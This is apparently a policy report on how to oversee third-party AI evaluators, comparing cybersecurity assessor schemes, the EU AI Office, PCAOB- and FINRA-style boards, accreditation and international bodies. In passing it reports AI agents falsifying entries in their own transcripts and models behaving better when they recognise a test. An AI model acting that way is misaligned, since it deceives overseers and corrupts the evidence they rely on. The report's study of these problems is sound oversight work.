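The Council can offer a weak firm a remediation programme. The firm pays for the programme and can usually keep assessing clients during it, but its entry on the public list turns red and reads "In Remediation" until the quality team is satisfied. Trustwave, one of the largest assessors, was once in remediation for its work checking payment software. A Council spokesperson told the payments magazine Digital Transactions that firms in remediation agree to notify their customers.

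How customers should interpret the notice is less clear. In its *QSA Remediation Statement*, the Council explains that a firm may enter remediation for poor documentation across a series of reports, or merely for letting its insurance lapse. In the same statement, the Council declares "full confidence" in every QSA on its website. A client choosing an assessor would want to know which kind of fault led to the red text.

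A firm that refuses or fails remediation loses its qualification. The Council can also revoke a qualification without warning for many violations, including plagiarised reports, cheating in exams and poor work. The firm has 30 days to appeal by post. Its name comes off the list, and if the cause was poor quality, it must wait two years before applying again.

The Council used this power on August 3, 2011, when it revoked the status of an assessor called CSO. It had ordered the firm to correct deficiencies and found the corrections inadequate, according to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation*. Bob Russo, then the Council's general manager, declined to discuss the case with the trade magazine SC Media but said it showed that the quality programme was working. He added that several firms had already gone through remediation and that a number had left the scheme voluntarily. A scheme is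 hard to judge by its revocations, because a low number could mean that assessors are good or that inspectors are lenient, and firms that expect trouble can leave before their status is revoked.

### Where the schemes have failed

The card industry registered assessors before it had a programme for inspecting them. ATM Marketplace's *PCI Security Standards Council launches quality-assurance program* (2008) reported that the Council launched one in November 2008, two years after its own founding. The analyst Avivah Litan told Digital Transactions that it was very easy to become a QSA and that the entry screening was "severely lacking". Russo disagreed, saying that the Council vetted firms' experience, training and insurance on entry and again every year. But he also said that Council staff would read more of the assessors' reports and start visiting their offices.

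FedRAMP was still receiving assessments with poor documentation and inaccurate testing from accredited firms, according to its proposal to revise its requirements for assessors. It had raised the problem with the assessors at a meeting in the 2024 fiscal year. Working with A2LA, it proposed changing six requirements, including those for taking part in exercises at a "cyber range" in Baltimore, a simulated network where staff can practise and demonstrate their skills.

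The rules in force since July address the same faults. Assessors must submit complete documents the first time, test accurately and resist pressure from the cloud company. Work done by someone without the required qualifications does not count. FedRAMP's "Actually Do Assessments" rule also requires each assessor to complete at least two assessments every two years. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether the work has improved.

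The best-documented failure is by the Cyber AB, which authorises CMMC assessor firms. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of these authorisations and found that the Cyber AB had applied ten of the twelve entry requirements properly. It had authorised two firms without keeping their signed agreements and codes of conduct on file, and four without verifying that the quality control lead held the required certificate. For all 11, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead available.

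These are lapses in paperwork, and the Inspector General did not show that any of the 11 firms had done a bad assessment. The more serious problem, which caused the lapses, was that the Pentagon had no procedure for checking the Cyber AB's decisions and planned to rely entirely on the Cyber AB meeting an international standard for accreditors. The written requirements therefore gave no assurance, because nobody was responsible for checking that the Cyber AB had enforced them.

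The Inspector General made ten recommendations. When the audit came out in January 2025, the Pentagon had completed one and agreed to act on four. The other five were unresolved, including the central recommendation that the Pentagon's chief information officer set up a quality check on the authorisation process.

Eighteen months later, the whole scheme was in doubt for a different reason. On July 13, 2026, Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that the department had suspended its plan to require outside certification but would keep self-assessments. The requirement would have applied to many contractors from November 10, according to Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*. Contractors still have to protect the information.

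Cost was the main complaint, especially from small contractors. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than half of respondents to a consultation supported the pause and that the scheme relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force outlined some short- and medium-term changes in October.

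Few contractors had yet been certified. In May, one consultant told ExecutiveGov that an estimated 1% or so of the 100,000 companies that needed this level of certification had it. In August, the Cyber AB put the number of certified contractors at about 2,000 and said the scheme had been on course to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. It warned that the assessors who had invested in the scheme might not survive another long wait for new rules. An AI scheme that depends on a legal duty to hire evaluators would face the same risk, because a government can suspend the duty much faster than evaluators can build up their staff.

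The Cyber AB's role depends on outside certification, so it has an interest in defending it, but one of its arguments draws on its own shortcomings. It had to meet the 110 requirements too, and it admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It explained that internal staff are in an awkward position because any fault they report to their managers can look like their own poor performance. An AI developer's safety team has the same difficulty when it reports faults to the developer's managers.

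### What an AI scheme could copy

An oversight body could adopt the rules on evidence almost unchanged. An evaluator would have to keep the exact version of the model it tested, or at least a reliable identifier for it, along with the prompts, settings, number of attempts and full transcripts. Before publishing, it would have to confirm that it had stored them. An inspector could then examine a doubtful result months later, and the cost would be modest.

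In AI evaluation, the developer often holds the records. The outside team that investigated OpenAI's agents in July began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, whereas in the card scheme the assessor's own qualified staff must choose the sample. FedRAMP also makes assessors responsible for preserving their evidence's chain of custody, a record of who has held it and whether anyone has altered it. An AI scheme would need both rules, and would have to bind developers as well as evaluators, because evaluators cannot preserve transcripts that developers don't let them take away.

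Checks on firms and individuals would also partly transfer to AI evaluation. A public register of approved people would help clients, who now have little more than LinkedIn profiles to judge evaluators by. But the Council can ask its assessors for well-known professional certificates that other organisations award and maintain. AI evaluation has no equally established certificates, so an oversight body would have to judge samples of a candidate's work or set its own exam.

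Practical exercises look more promising than written exams. In FedRAMP's cyber range, the examiner knows in advance which weaknesses an assessor should find. An oversight body could similarly give candidates a model it has trained to have a hidden ability and see who discovers it. This would test elicitation directly, which a review of qualifications cannot do.

The mentor system suits a field with few experienced people, and approving firms for only some kinds of work suits a field whose evaluators specialise.

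Graduated sanctions are worth copying for AI evaluators, provided the oversight body discloses faults immediately. The payment card scheme lets a firm in remediation keep working, and FedRAMP gives assessors 75 days to fix a fault before it marks them publicly. METR's last two reviews of Anthropic models came only three weeks apart, so with a similar delay, an AI evaluator with a known fault could report on several models before the public learned of it. The oversight body would also need to say which of the evaluator's past results the fault affected.

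### Where the comparison breaks down

Cybersecurity assessors work from agreed lists. A CMMC assessor has 110 requirements, broken down into 320 more specific objectives, and can often check directly whether a contractor meets them, for example by seeing whether it requires a second proof of identity at login. AI evaluators have no comparable list, and there is no agreement on how much elicitation is enough.

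The card scheme's promise to follow the procedures "without deviation" would do harm in AI evaluation, because a good evaluator who sees a model behave strangely should depart from the plan and investigate. An inspector then has to judge whether the evaluator's choices were sensible, which takes more expertise than checking that every step was completed.

Assessing against a list can also encourage paperwork for its own sake. The Cyber AB supports outside assessment, but it described writing policies to match the wording that assessors look for and holding exercises only to satisfy the assessment. It thought that much of the documentation did little for its security. An AI scheme that inspected only files would give evaluators the same incentive, and a weak test would pass if it was well documented. To detect weak tests, the oversight body would have to rerun some of them, which the card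 scheme's audits don't do.

The difference in numbers matters just as much. About 2,000 contractors have hired CMMC assessors, an average of roughly 18 for each firm, and any assessor can lose a client and find another. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Several ordinary rules would behave differently in so small a market:

- **Minimum activity.** FedRAMP's two assessments in two years keep assessors in practice. In AI, a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could help end its recognition simply by not inviting it back.
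- **References.** The card scheme wants two recent client references from each new firm. A new AI evaluator could get those only from companies like the ones it hopes to test, which would favour evaluators that developers already know.
- **Advising and assessing.** FedRAMP bars an assessor for two years from any cloud service on which it has given advice. AI models last months, so a ban that applied to one model would expire with it. A ban that covered the whole developer could leave no competent evaluator for some tests.
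- **Redaction.** Assessors can send the Council reports with the client's details removed. With so few developers, an inspector could probably guess whose model a report described, so the body would need strong confidentiality rules of its own.
- **Removal.** If the Cyber AB removed one of its 110 firms, clients would have plenty of others. If an AI body removed one of the few evaluators able to test for deception, there might be no replacement, and the body would be reluctant to do it.

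One advantage of the small market is that an AI oversight body could review every important evaluation, since there might be only a few dozen a year. The Council has to sample because its assessors produce more reports than it could examine closely.

Cybersecurity schemes also have to deal with systems that change after an assessment. A contractor can pass and install insecure software the next day. The Cyber AB says a contractor has to watch for such changes constantly and ask for a reassessment if it alters its systems significantly. But a payment network usually changes little in six months, while an AI developer may replace its model twice in that time, or change the model's behaviour through further training without changing its name. A yearly certificate would therefore be weak evidence about the model in use. The evaluator's approval could still last a year or two, since a team's competence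 changes more slowly, but each finding about a model would have to lapse when the model changed significantly. Somebody would have to define which changes are significant, and the cybersecurity rulebooks offer little help with that.

Evidence about AI models can also be less reliable than evidence about cybersecurity. Unlike a firewall, an AI model sometimes recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. An evaluator could therefore follow every rule on storing evidence and still have a misleading file.

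Breaches give cybersecurity a rough check on its assessors. The Council has a separate class of approved forensic investigators for thefts of card data, and assessors must not interfere with their work. If the investigators find a vulnerability that had been there for years, it casts doubt on the earlier assessment. AI safety evaluations often concern harms that have never happened, and nobody wants to wait for those harms to find out whether an evaluation was sound. Lesser incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can serve the same purpose, but only if someone independent of both the developer and the evaluator that passed the model has the right to investigate them.

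## Choosing the kind of body

Cybersecurity assessors answer to several kinds of body, and there are even more options for overseeing AI evaluators. By December 2026, politicians, company heads and researchers had proposed a federal agency, a board like the one that oversees American company auditors, a self-regulatory body funded by developers, accreditation through existing standards bodies, and an international network.

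The proposals are hard to compare because some describe a body that tests models and others describe one that checks the testers. An organisation could be very good at finding biological risks in a model but bad at judging other testing laboratories, and if it did both jobs it would be inspecting its own competitors. Anyone designing oversight of evaluators therefore needs to know how well each kind of body would judge evaluators.

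### What to judge them by

Six criteria cover most of what the proposals disagree about.

A body with legal power can demand records and models, punish bad work and keep unapproved evaluators out of official business. The outside team at OpenAI had none of these powers and had to keep to the dates and questions it had agreed with the company.

The body's expertise depends largely on what it pays. Inspectors must understand elicitation well enough to find flaws in specialists' work, and anyone who can do that can also get a job with a developer.

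Independence from developers and independence from ministers need separate scores, because strengthening one often weakens the other. A body that depends on developers for funding may go easy on them. If ministers run it instead, it may favour the companies they like.

Speed means how long it takes to set up the body and how long the body then takes to change a rule. Secrets include developers' trade secrets and test results that would help an attacker. Acceptance abroad matters because developers sell the same model almost everywhere, and a foreign government that distrusts the overseer will want its own tests.

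It makes sense to require legal power and independence from industry, and then use the other criteria to choose among the remaining options. A body with enough money can hire experts, and good procedures can protect secrets. But a body can't give itself legal power, and one that developers control has little reason to seek it.

### A government agency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from its first day to block an AI model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others asked Congress to let government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

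The Trump administration has so far rejected this option. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, but the president's June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. An American agency with a veto over releases would need an act of Congress.

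Europe already has a public body with strong powers, the European Commission's AI Office. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Office can start with a "structured dialogue", asking a developer about its internal tests and safeguards. It can also formally demand documents. It can evaluate the model if doubt remains about whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk at European level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

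The detailed rules came into force on August 10. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says they cover how developers must give access, how the Commission selects experts, and how it protects confidential information. According to the law firm CMS, the draft let the Commission require a developer to give access to its source code, the model's weights and the servers that host the model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* notes that the draft also set criteria for experts' independence and an open procedure for choosing them.

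If a developer refuses, the Commission can restrict its model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have no comparable powers.

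The Office's weak point is capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained these powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also can't use its powers to respond to incidents it doesn't know about. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

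The European Commission vets the experts it appoints for its own evaluations, but it doesn't supervise the evaluators that developers hire. The AI Office has begun to consider what qualifications and independence those evaluators should have. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the subject. The Office could turn that work into a register of evaluators if the law gave it the job.

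American critics worry less about staffing than about the president. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that no federal AI agency could be independent. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. The president could therefore dismiss an official for blocking or approving a model against the president's wishes. This concern is more than theoretical, because in the autumn the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers and planned to bring senior CAISSI officials into its own offices.

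The objection is strongest against an agency that approves models. An agency that only oversaw evaluators would make more routine decisions, such as whether a laboratory had kept its transcripts, so politicians would have less to gain from interfering. Congress could also require the agency to explain its decisions publicly and let evaluators challenge them in court. This would reduce the danger, but an administration could still press for an evaluator to be removed because its findings embarrassed a favoured company. Europe is not free of the problem either, because the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also negotiates trade with Washington.

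### A chartered board

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, deep and secure access to frontier developers, with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to hold them to account. The nonprofit would get its legitimacy from the government, which would give final approval to its standards. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation and change its own methods at the pace of the private sector.

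The idea comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American auditors had largely supervised themselves, with firms reviewing one another's quality controls. The Act made it unlawful for a firm to audit a listed company without registering with the board, so registration is in practice a licence.

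The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation with public powers. It registers audit firms, writes the standards for audits, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and can fine firms or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's five full-time members, approves its rules and budget, and can overturn its penalties. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants, which keeps the profession in a minority. Members may not share in the profits of an audit firm.

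Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, set largely by their size, so a company can't reduce its fee by complaining about the board, and an audit firm can't cut the board's funding by leaving. The staff are outside the civil service, so the board can offer higher salaries than an ordinary agency, if the SEC approves the budget. An AI board could copy both arrangements, with a compulsory fee on frontier developers.

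The PCAOB is less independent of politics than its private status suggests. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected board members from dismissal without good cause. The SEC can now remove them at will, and if Gadinis reads the *Slaughter* decision correctly, the president can remove SEC commissioners at will too. The SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chair in June 2021, and the next chair left in July 2025, in each case a few months after a change of president. A chartered board adds a layer of people between the White House and an inspection, which helps in individual cases but wouldn't stop a determined administration.

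Gadinis raises a more practical objection by asking what California's newly registered auditors will be "inspecting against". Accounting has one set of rules for how companies present their finances and another for how auditors check them. AI has no settled version of either. A board created now could show that an evaluator had failed to keep its notes, but it would struggle to prove that the evaluator's conclusion was wrong.

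The PCAOB had an easier start, but it too began with imperfect rules. In 2003 it adopted the profession's existing audit standards on an interim basis, then replaced them over many years. An AI board could likewise start with existing material, such as the minimum conditions for independence in AEF-1 and NIST's guidance on measuring uplift. Early inspections would find careless work more reliably than bad science, but they would still be useful because nobody currently checks for either.

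The PCAOB spreads its costs over thousands of listed companies, but an AI board would have only a handful of developers to charge and perhaps a few dozen evaluators to inspect. Lawmakers could reduce overheads by giving the work to a separate division of an existing board, though the fee per developer would probably still not be small.

The PCAOB inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years China refused to let its inspectors in. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors, and in 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access. An overseer can inspect firms abroad if access to its home market is valuable enough, although other governments may resent the pressure.

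### An industry-funded self-regulator

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the proposal that has attracted the most attention. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals and is funded by its members' fees. The SEC supervises it. FINRA's rules have force because almost any firm that deals in securities with the public must be a member.

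Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would have seats on the board. Most of the money would probably come from industry, since the body would have to pay for scarce talent and a lot of computing power. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help test for national security risks.

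Once the process was shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass it before being sold in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them hidden from developers, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

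Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's plan. But third-party evaluators have only a minor part in it. The proposed body would encourage "an ecosystem of third-party auditors" to help with its tests, and Hassabis doesn't say who would check their work or the body's own.

#### What the White House did with the idea

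Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from industry (carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had worked on the proposal. According to Bloomberg, the regulator would answer to the SEC, but Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury wanted it to answer to a Treasury official.

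A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation then circulated within the administration and stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Two weeks later the White House produced a much lighter accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI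 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation.

FINRA can examine, fine and expel its members, and the SEC can overrule it. The accord includes no such powers or oversight. Each company chooses its own auditor, nobody inspects the auditors, and a company that ignores the accord breaks no law. As of early December, the body Hassabis had wanted by the end of the year did not exist.

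#### Would it be independent?

The case for a self-regulator is mostly about competence. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas sets it out in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Government knows less about AI than developers do, its procedures are slow, and its institutions are poorly suited to the investment that the science of evaluation needs. Other countries might also accept an independent body's findings more readily than the US government's. Frazier considers this argument serious but incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers.

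One of those barriers affects the removal of evaluators. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI overseer in the United States would need a public body able to review its removals before they took effect, which would delay its heaviest penalty.

Industry funding is a bigger problem. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the mortgage securities they rated and whose ratings lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's answer is a board with more public members than industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that this is enough, since public members can acquire conflicts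 of interest over time and draw the board's attention away from the public. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, also draws on finance to argue that self-regulators can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

Supporters of the Hassabis plan could point to the PCAOB, which industry funds without anyone calling it captive, but the PCAOB's fee is compulsory and the SEC appoints its board. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of any one of them. An AI body might get most of its budget from five or six companies, and if payment were voluntary, one member could force it to dismiss staff by withholding its money. A compulsory levy and publicly appointed directors would make the Hassabis plan much safer, but they would also make the body a chartered board.

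### Accreditation through existing standards bodies

Accreditation needs no new institution. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner the International Electrotechnical Commission already publish standards for organisations that do testing, inspection and certification. National accreditors, such as A2LA in the United States and the UK Accreditation Service, send assessors to check whether an organisation meets these standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for Britain relies on this system.

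Different standards suit different parts of an evaluator's work. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to show that their staff are competent and their methods valid, estimate the uncertainty in their results, and compare those results with other laboratories'. It would fit an evaluator that measures, for example, how well a model helps with chemistry. ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which rely more on professional judgement, and FedRAMP already requires it of its assessors. The 2012 edition has a category for units inside the company whose work they inspect, so a developer's own testing team could in principle apply for accreditation.

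ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one written for AI. It applies to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying and handling risks, but not that a given model is safe, so a developer could hold one while releasing a model that failed every test for deception.

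Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. Gaining acceptance abroad takes little extra work, because accreditors in different countries assess one another and recognise one another's certificates.

A laboratory can validate a method for measuring lead in water by testing samples whose lead content it already knows, but no one has an AI model whose danger is known in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues point out that frontier assessment is not a settled science, that models outgrow benchmarks, and that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. An accreditor could therefore confirm that an evaluator follows its own procedure without learning whether the procedure detects anything that matters.

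Even so, some of the practices in ISO/IEC 17025 would improve evaluations now. If three evaluators tested the same model for the same ability and got very different scores, clients would have reason to doubt all three. Requiring evaluators to state the uncertainty in their results would also stop them from presenting a single run as a finding.

Unless the law requires accreditation, an evaluator that loses it can keep working for any client that doesn't require it either. An AI regulator could follow FedRAMP and refuse reports from unaccredited evaluators. It would also have to check the accreditor's decisions, which the Pentagon failed to do with the Cyber AB.

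### An international network

Frontier models are used across borders, but most of the proposed overseers are national. Hassabis hopes that an American body would lead other countries towards shared standards. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an industry-funded American body as the arbiter of international rules. They recommend giving allied governments seats on it from the start.

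The existing network of government safety institutes runs joint tests, but no member can use it to compel a developer to take part, and it has no authority over private evaluators.

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The compact, which is currently a plan for negotiations, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The commitment to independent checks is the one relevant to evaluators, and its value will depend on whether governments agree on who may do the checking.

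Politics is the obvious obstacle to an international body. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An arrangement would leave out the developers of many of the best openly available models if China didn't join, and most frontier developers if the United States didn't. Each government would also have a reason to protect its own companies' secrets from the others.

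Accounting is a somewhat encouraging precedent, though separating its international standard-setters from the industry took decades. Gadinis describes how the profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in London in 1973. It operated as a club for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 a new structure separated the people who wrote the standards from the industry that paid for them. These standard-setters worked full time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no say over the standards.

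More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. The United States still does not, and uses rules from its own board, which has a similar design. International agreement on how to test AI could therefore be useful even if some countries stayed out. But the London board only writes rules and leaves national authorities to enforce them. An AI equivalent could tell evaluators everywhere what a sound chemistry test requires, but each country would still need somebody to inspect the evaluators.

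### Dividing the work

Nguyen and colleagues do not object in principle to a FINRA-style body under the SEC, but they argue that its success depends on five questions that its supporters had left open. They think these questions were always harder than the choice between institutional forms. Two of the three have worked inside government, Vinh Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi as chief AI adviser at NIST.

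- How can the body be independent if industry pays for it?
- How should it handle findings that are themselves matters of national security? With early access to every frontier developer, it would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If security agencies took it over, though, the public would learn little from it.
- Why should allies and the public regard it as legitimate? People who worry about jobs, privacy and inequality may not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.
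- Will it have guaranteed access to models, and where will it find staff when most of the expertise is in private companies?
- What can it measure with any confidence, given the state of the science and the speed at which models change?

The essay mainly recommends separating three functions, in both structure and funding. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it would take no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains AI benchmarks, so that results from different evaluators could be compared. Institutions with a record of public service would run or coordinate the evaluations. The essay suggests pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

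The separation would let a developer pay for the equipment without influencing what counts as a pass. It would also meet the Federation of American Scientists' objection to letting one official both set and apply a standard. Nguyen and colleagues would require developers to promise funding and access, including access to internal models, for several years in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. They would have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of individual models.

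The plan doesn't identify a source for the neutral funding, which in practice would have to come from taxpayers, philanthropists or a compulsory levy. It would make evaluation a profession with conflict-of-interest rules, but it gives nobody the job of inspecting evaluators and disciplining the bad ones. The plan needs this oversight as a fourth function, and the institutions that run the evaluations shouldn't be responsible for it.

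*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) considers which evaluations private firms should do at all. It compares auditing in nine regimes from other industries and concludes that the right division of work between public and private bodies depends on how dangerous the activity is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Advanced AI scores high on all three, so the paper recommends that public bodies be directly involved in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially "white-box" and "grey-box" tests, in which the evaluator can see all or some of the model's inner workings.

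Private evaluators could handle the rest under public oversight. Their work could include black-box tests, which use a model through its ordinary inputs and outputs, and audits of a company's governance and security, for which other industries have established methods. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff, while the EU's evaluation unit has 36.

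Since the paper was written, METR has gained deep access to Anthropic's internal information, which suggests that private evaluators can be trusted with more than the paper assumed. But METR got this access by invitation and could publish little of what it found most informative. The argument for a public body remains strong for tests of whether a model could help build a weapon. The National Security Agency already administers classified benchmarks under the June order, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and private evaluators could not easily reproduce them.

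### Scoring the options

If the overseer must have legal power and be independent of industry, only the agency and the chartered board qualify. In the United States, the board is slightly better because it can pay more and is a little more independent of the president. In a country whose regulators are better protected from ministers, an agency would work as well and be simpler to create. Competing private verifiers licensed by government, as in California's new law, would still need one of these bodies to oversee them, as would insurers that checked evaluators.

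The other options are more useful combined with a board than as alternatives to it. A board could require accreditation for entry, so that it wouldn't have to write its own rules on laboratory management. It could also adopt technical standards from an international group, if one emerged, and leave classified tests to a government agency. A self-regulator might be quickest to start, but its founding agreement should include a compulsory levy, public control of appointments and a deadline for both to take effect. Without a deadline, the companies would have no reason to give up control of a body that suited them.

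The scores assume that each body has the design its supporters describe.

**How five kinds of body would do at overseeing AI evaluators**

| Criterion | Government agency | Chartered board (PCAOB model) | Industry-funded self-regulator (FINRA model) | Accreditation | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Good: a statute can let it demand models and impose fines | Good: registration can be compulsory, with fines and removal | Fair: weak while voluntary, stronger once membership is compulsory | Poor: can only withdraw a certificate, unless a law requires one | Poor: no authority over companies or evaluators |
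| Expertise and pay | Fair: government salaries; the EU unit has 36 staff | Good: sets pay outside the civil service | Good: industry can supply money, computing power and staff | Fair: knows laboratories well, frontier AI much less | Fair: can pool national experts, who are scarce everywhere |
| Independence from industry | Good: public money and public appointments | Good: compulsory fees and few seats for the profession | Poor: a few developers supply most of the budget | Fair: evaluators pay the accreditor that judges them | Fair: public members, but developers control access |
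| Independence from government | Poor in the US: the president can dismiss its leaders | Fair: one step removed, but the SEC controls appointments | Fair: private board, but a public supervisor can overrule it | Good: ministers have little part in decisions | Poor: each government protects its own companies |
| Speed | Fair: slow to create; rules can take months | Fair: needs a statute, then writes its own rules | Good: can start by agreement and update tests quarterly | Fair: can start now, but ISO standards take years to change | Poor: needs many governments to agree |
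| Handling of secrets | Good: has cleared staff and classified facilities | Fair: can protect trade secrets, needs a link to security agencies | Fair: could hold models from every developer, so spies would target it | Fair: used to business secrets, not classified results | Poor: governments won't share their most sensitive findings |
| Acceptance abroad | Fair: depends on relations with that government | Fair: can reach foreign firms through market access | Poor: allies may distrust an American industry body | Good: accreditors recognise one another's certificates | Good among members, if the main AI powers join |

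## Licensing private organisations to assess developers

A chartered board could supervise evaluators, but a law would still have to define what they check and require developers to hire them. American lawmakers have drafted the most detailed plan for such a law. The government would set a target, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and license private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge whether developers meet it. The IVOs would choose their own methods and compete for developers' business. The office that licenses the IVOs would also oversee them.

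### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, had long argued that governments should let private firms compete to regulate. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They thought officials lacked the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves would not answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Each company could choose its regulator and switch to another.

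With self-driving cars, for example, a government might set a maximum accident rate and let private regulators decide how to meet it. One might test cars in simulation before sale, while another might use onboard monitors to track them on the road. Carmakers would prefer the method that cost them least, but a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often would lose its licence. Officials would only have to count crashes, which is much easier than understanding the software.

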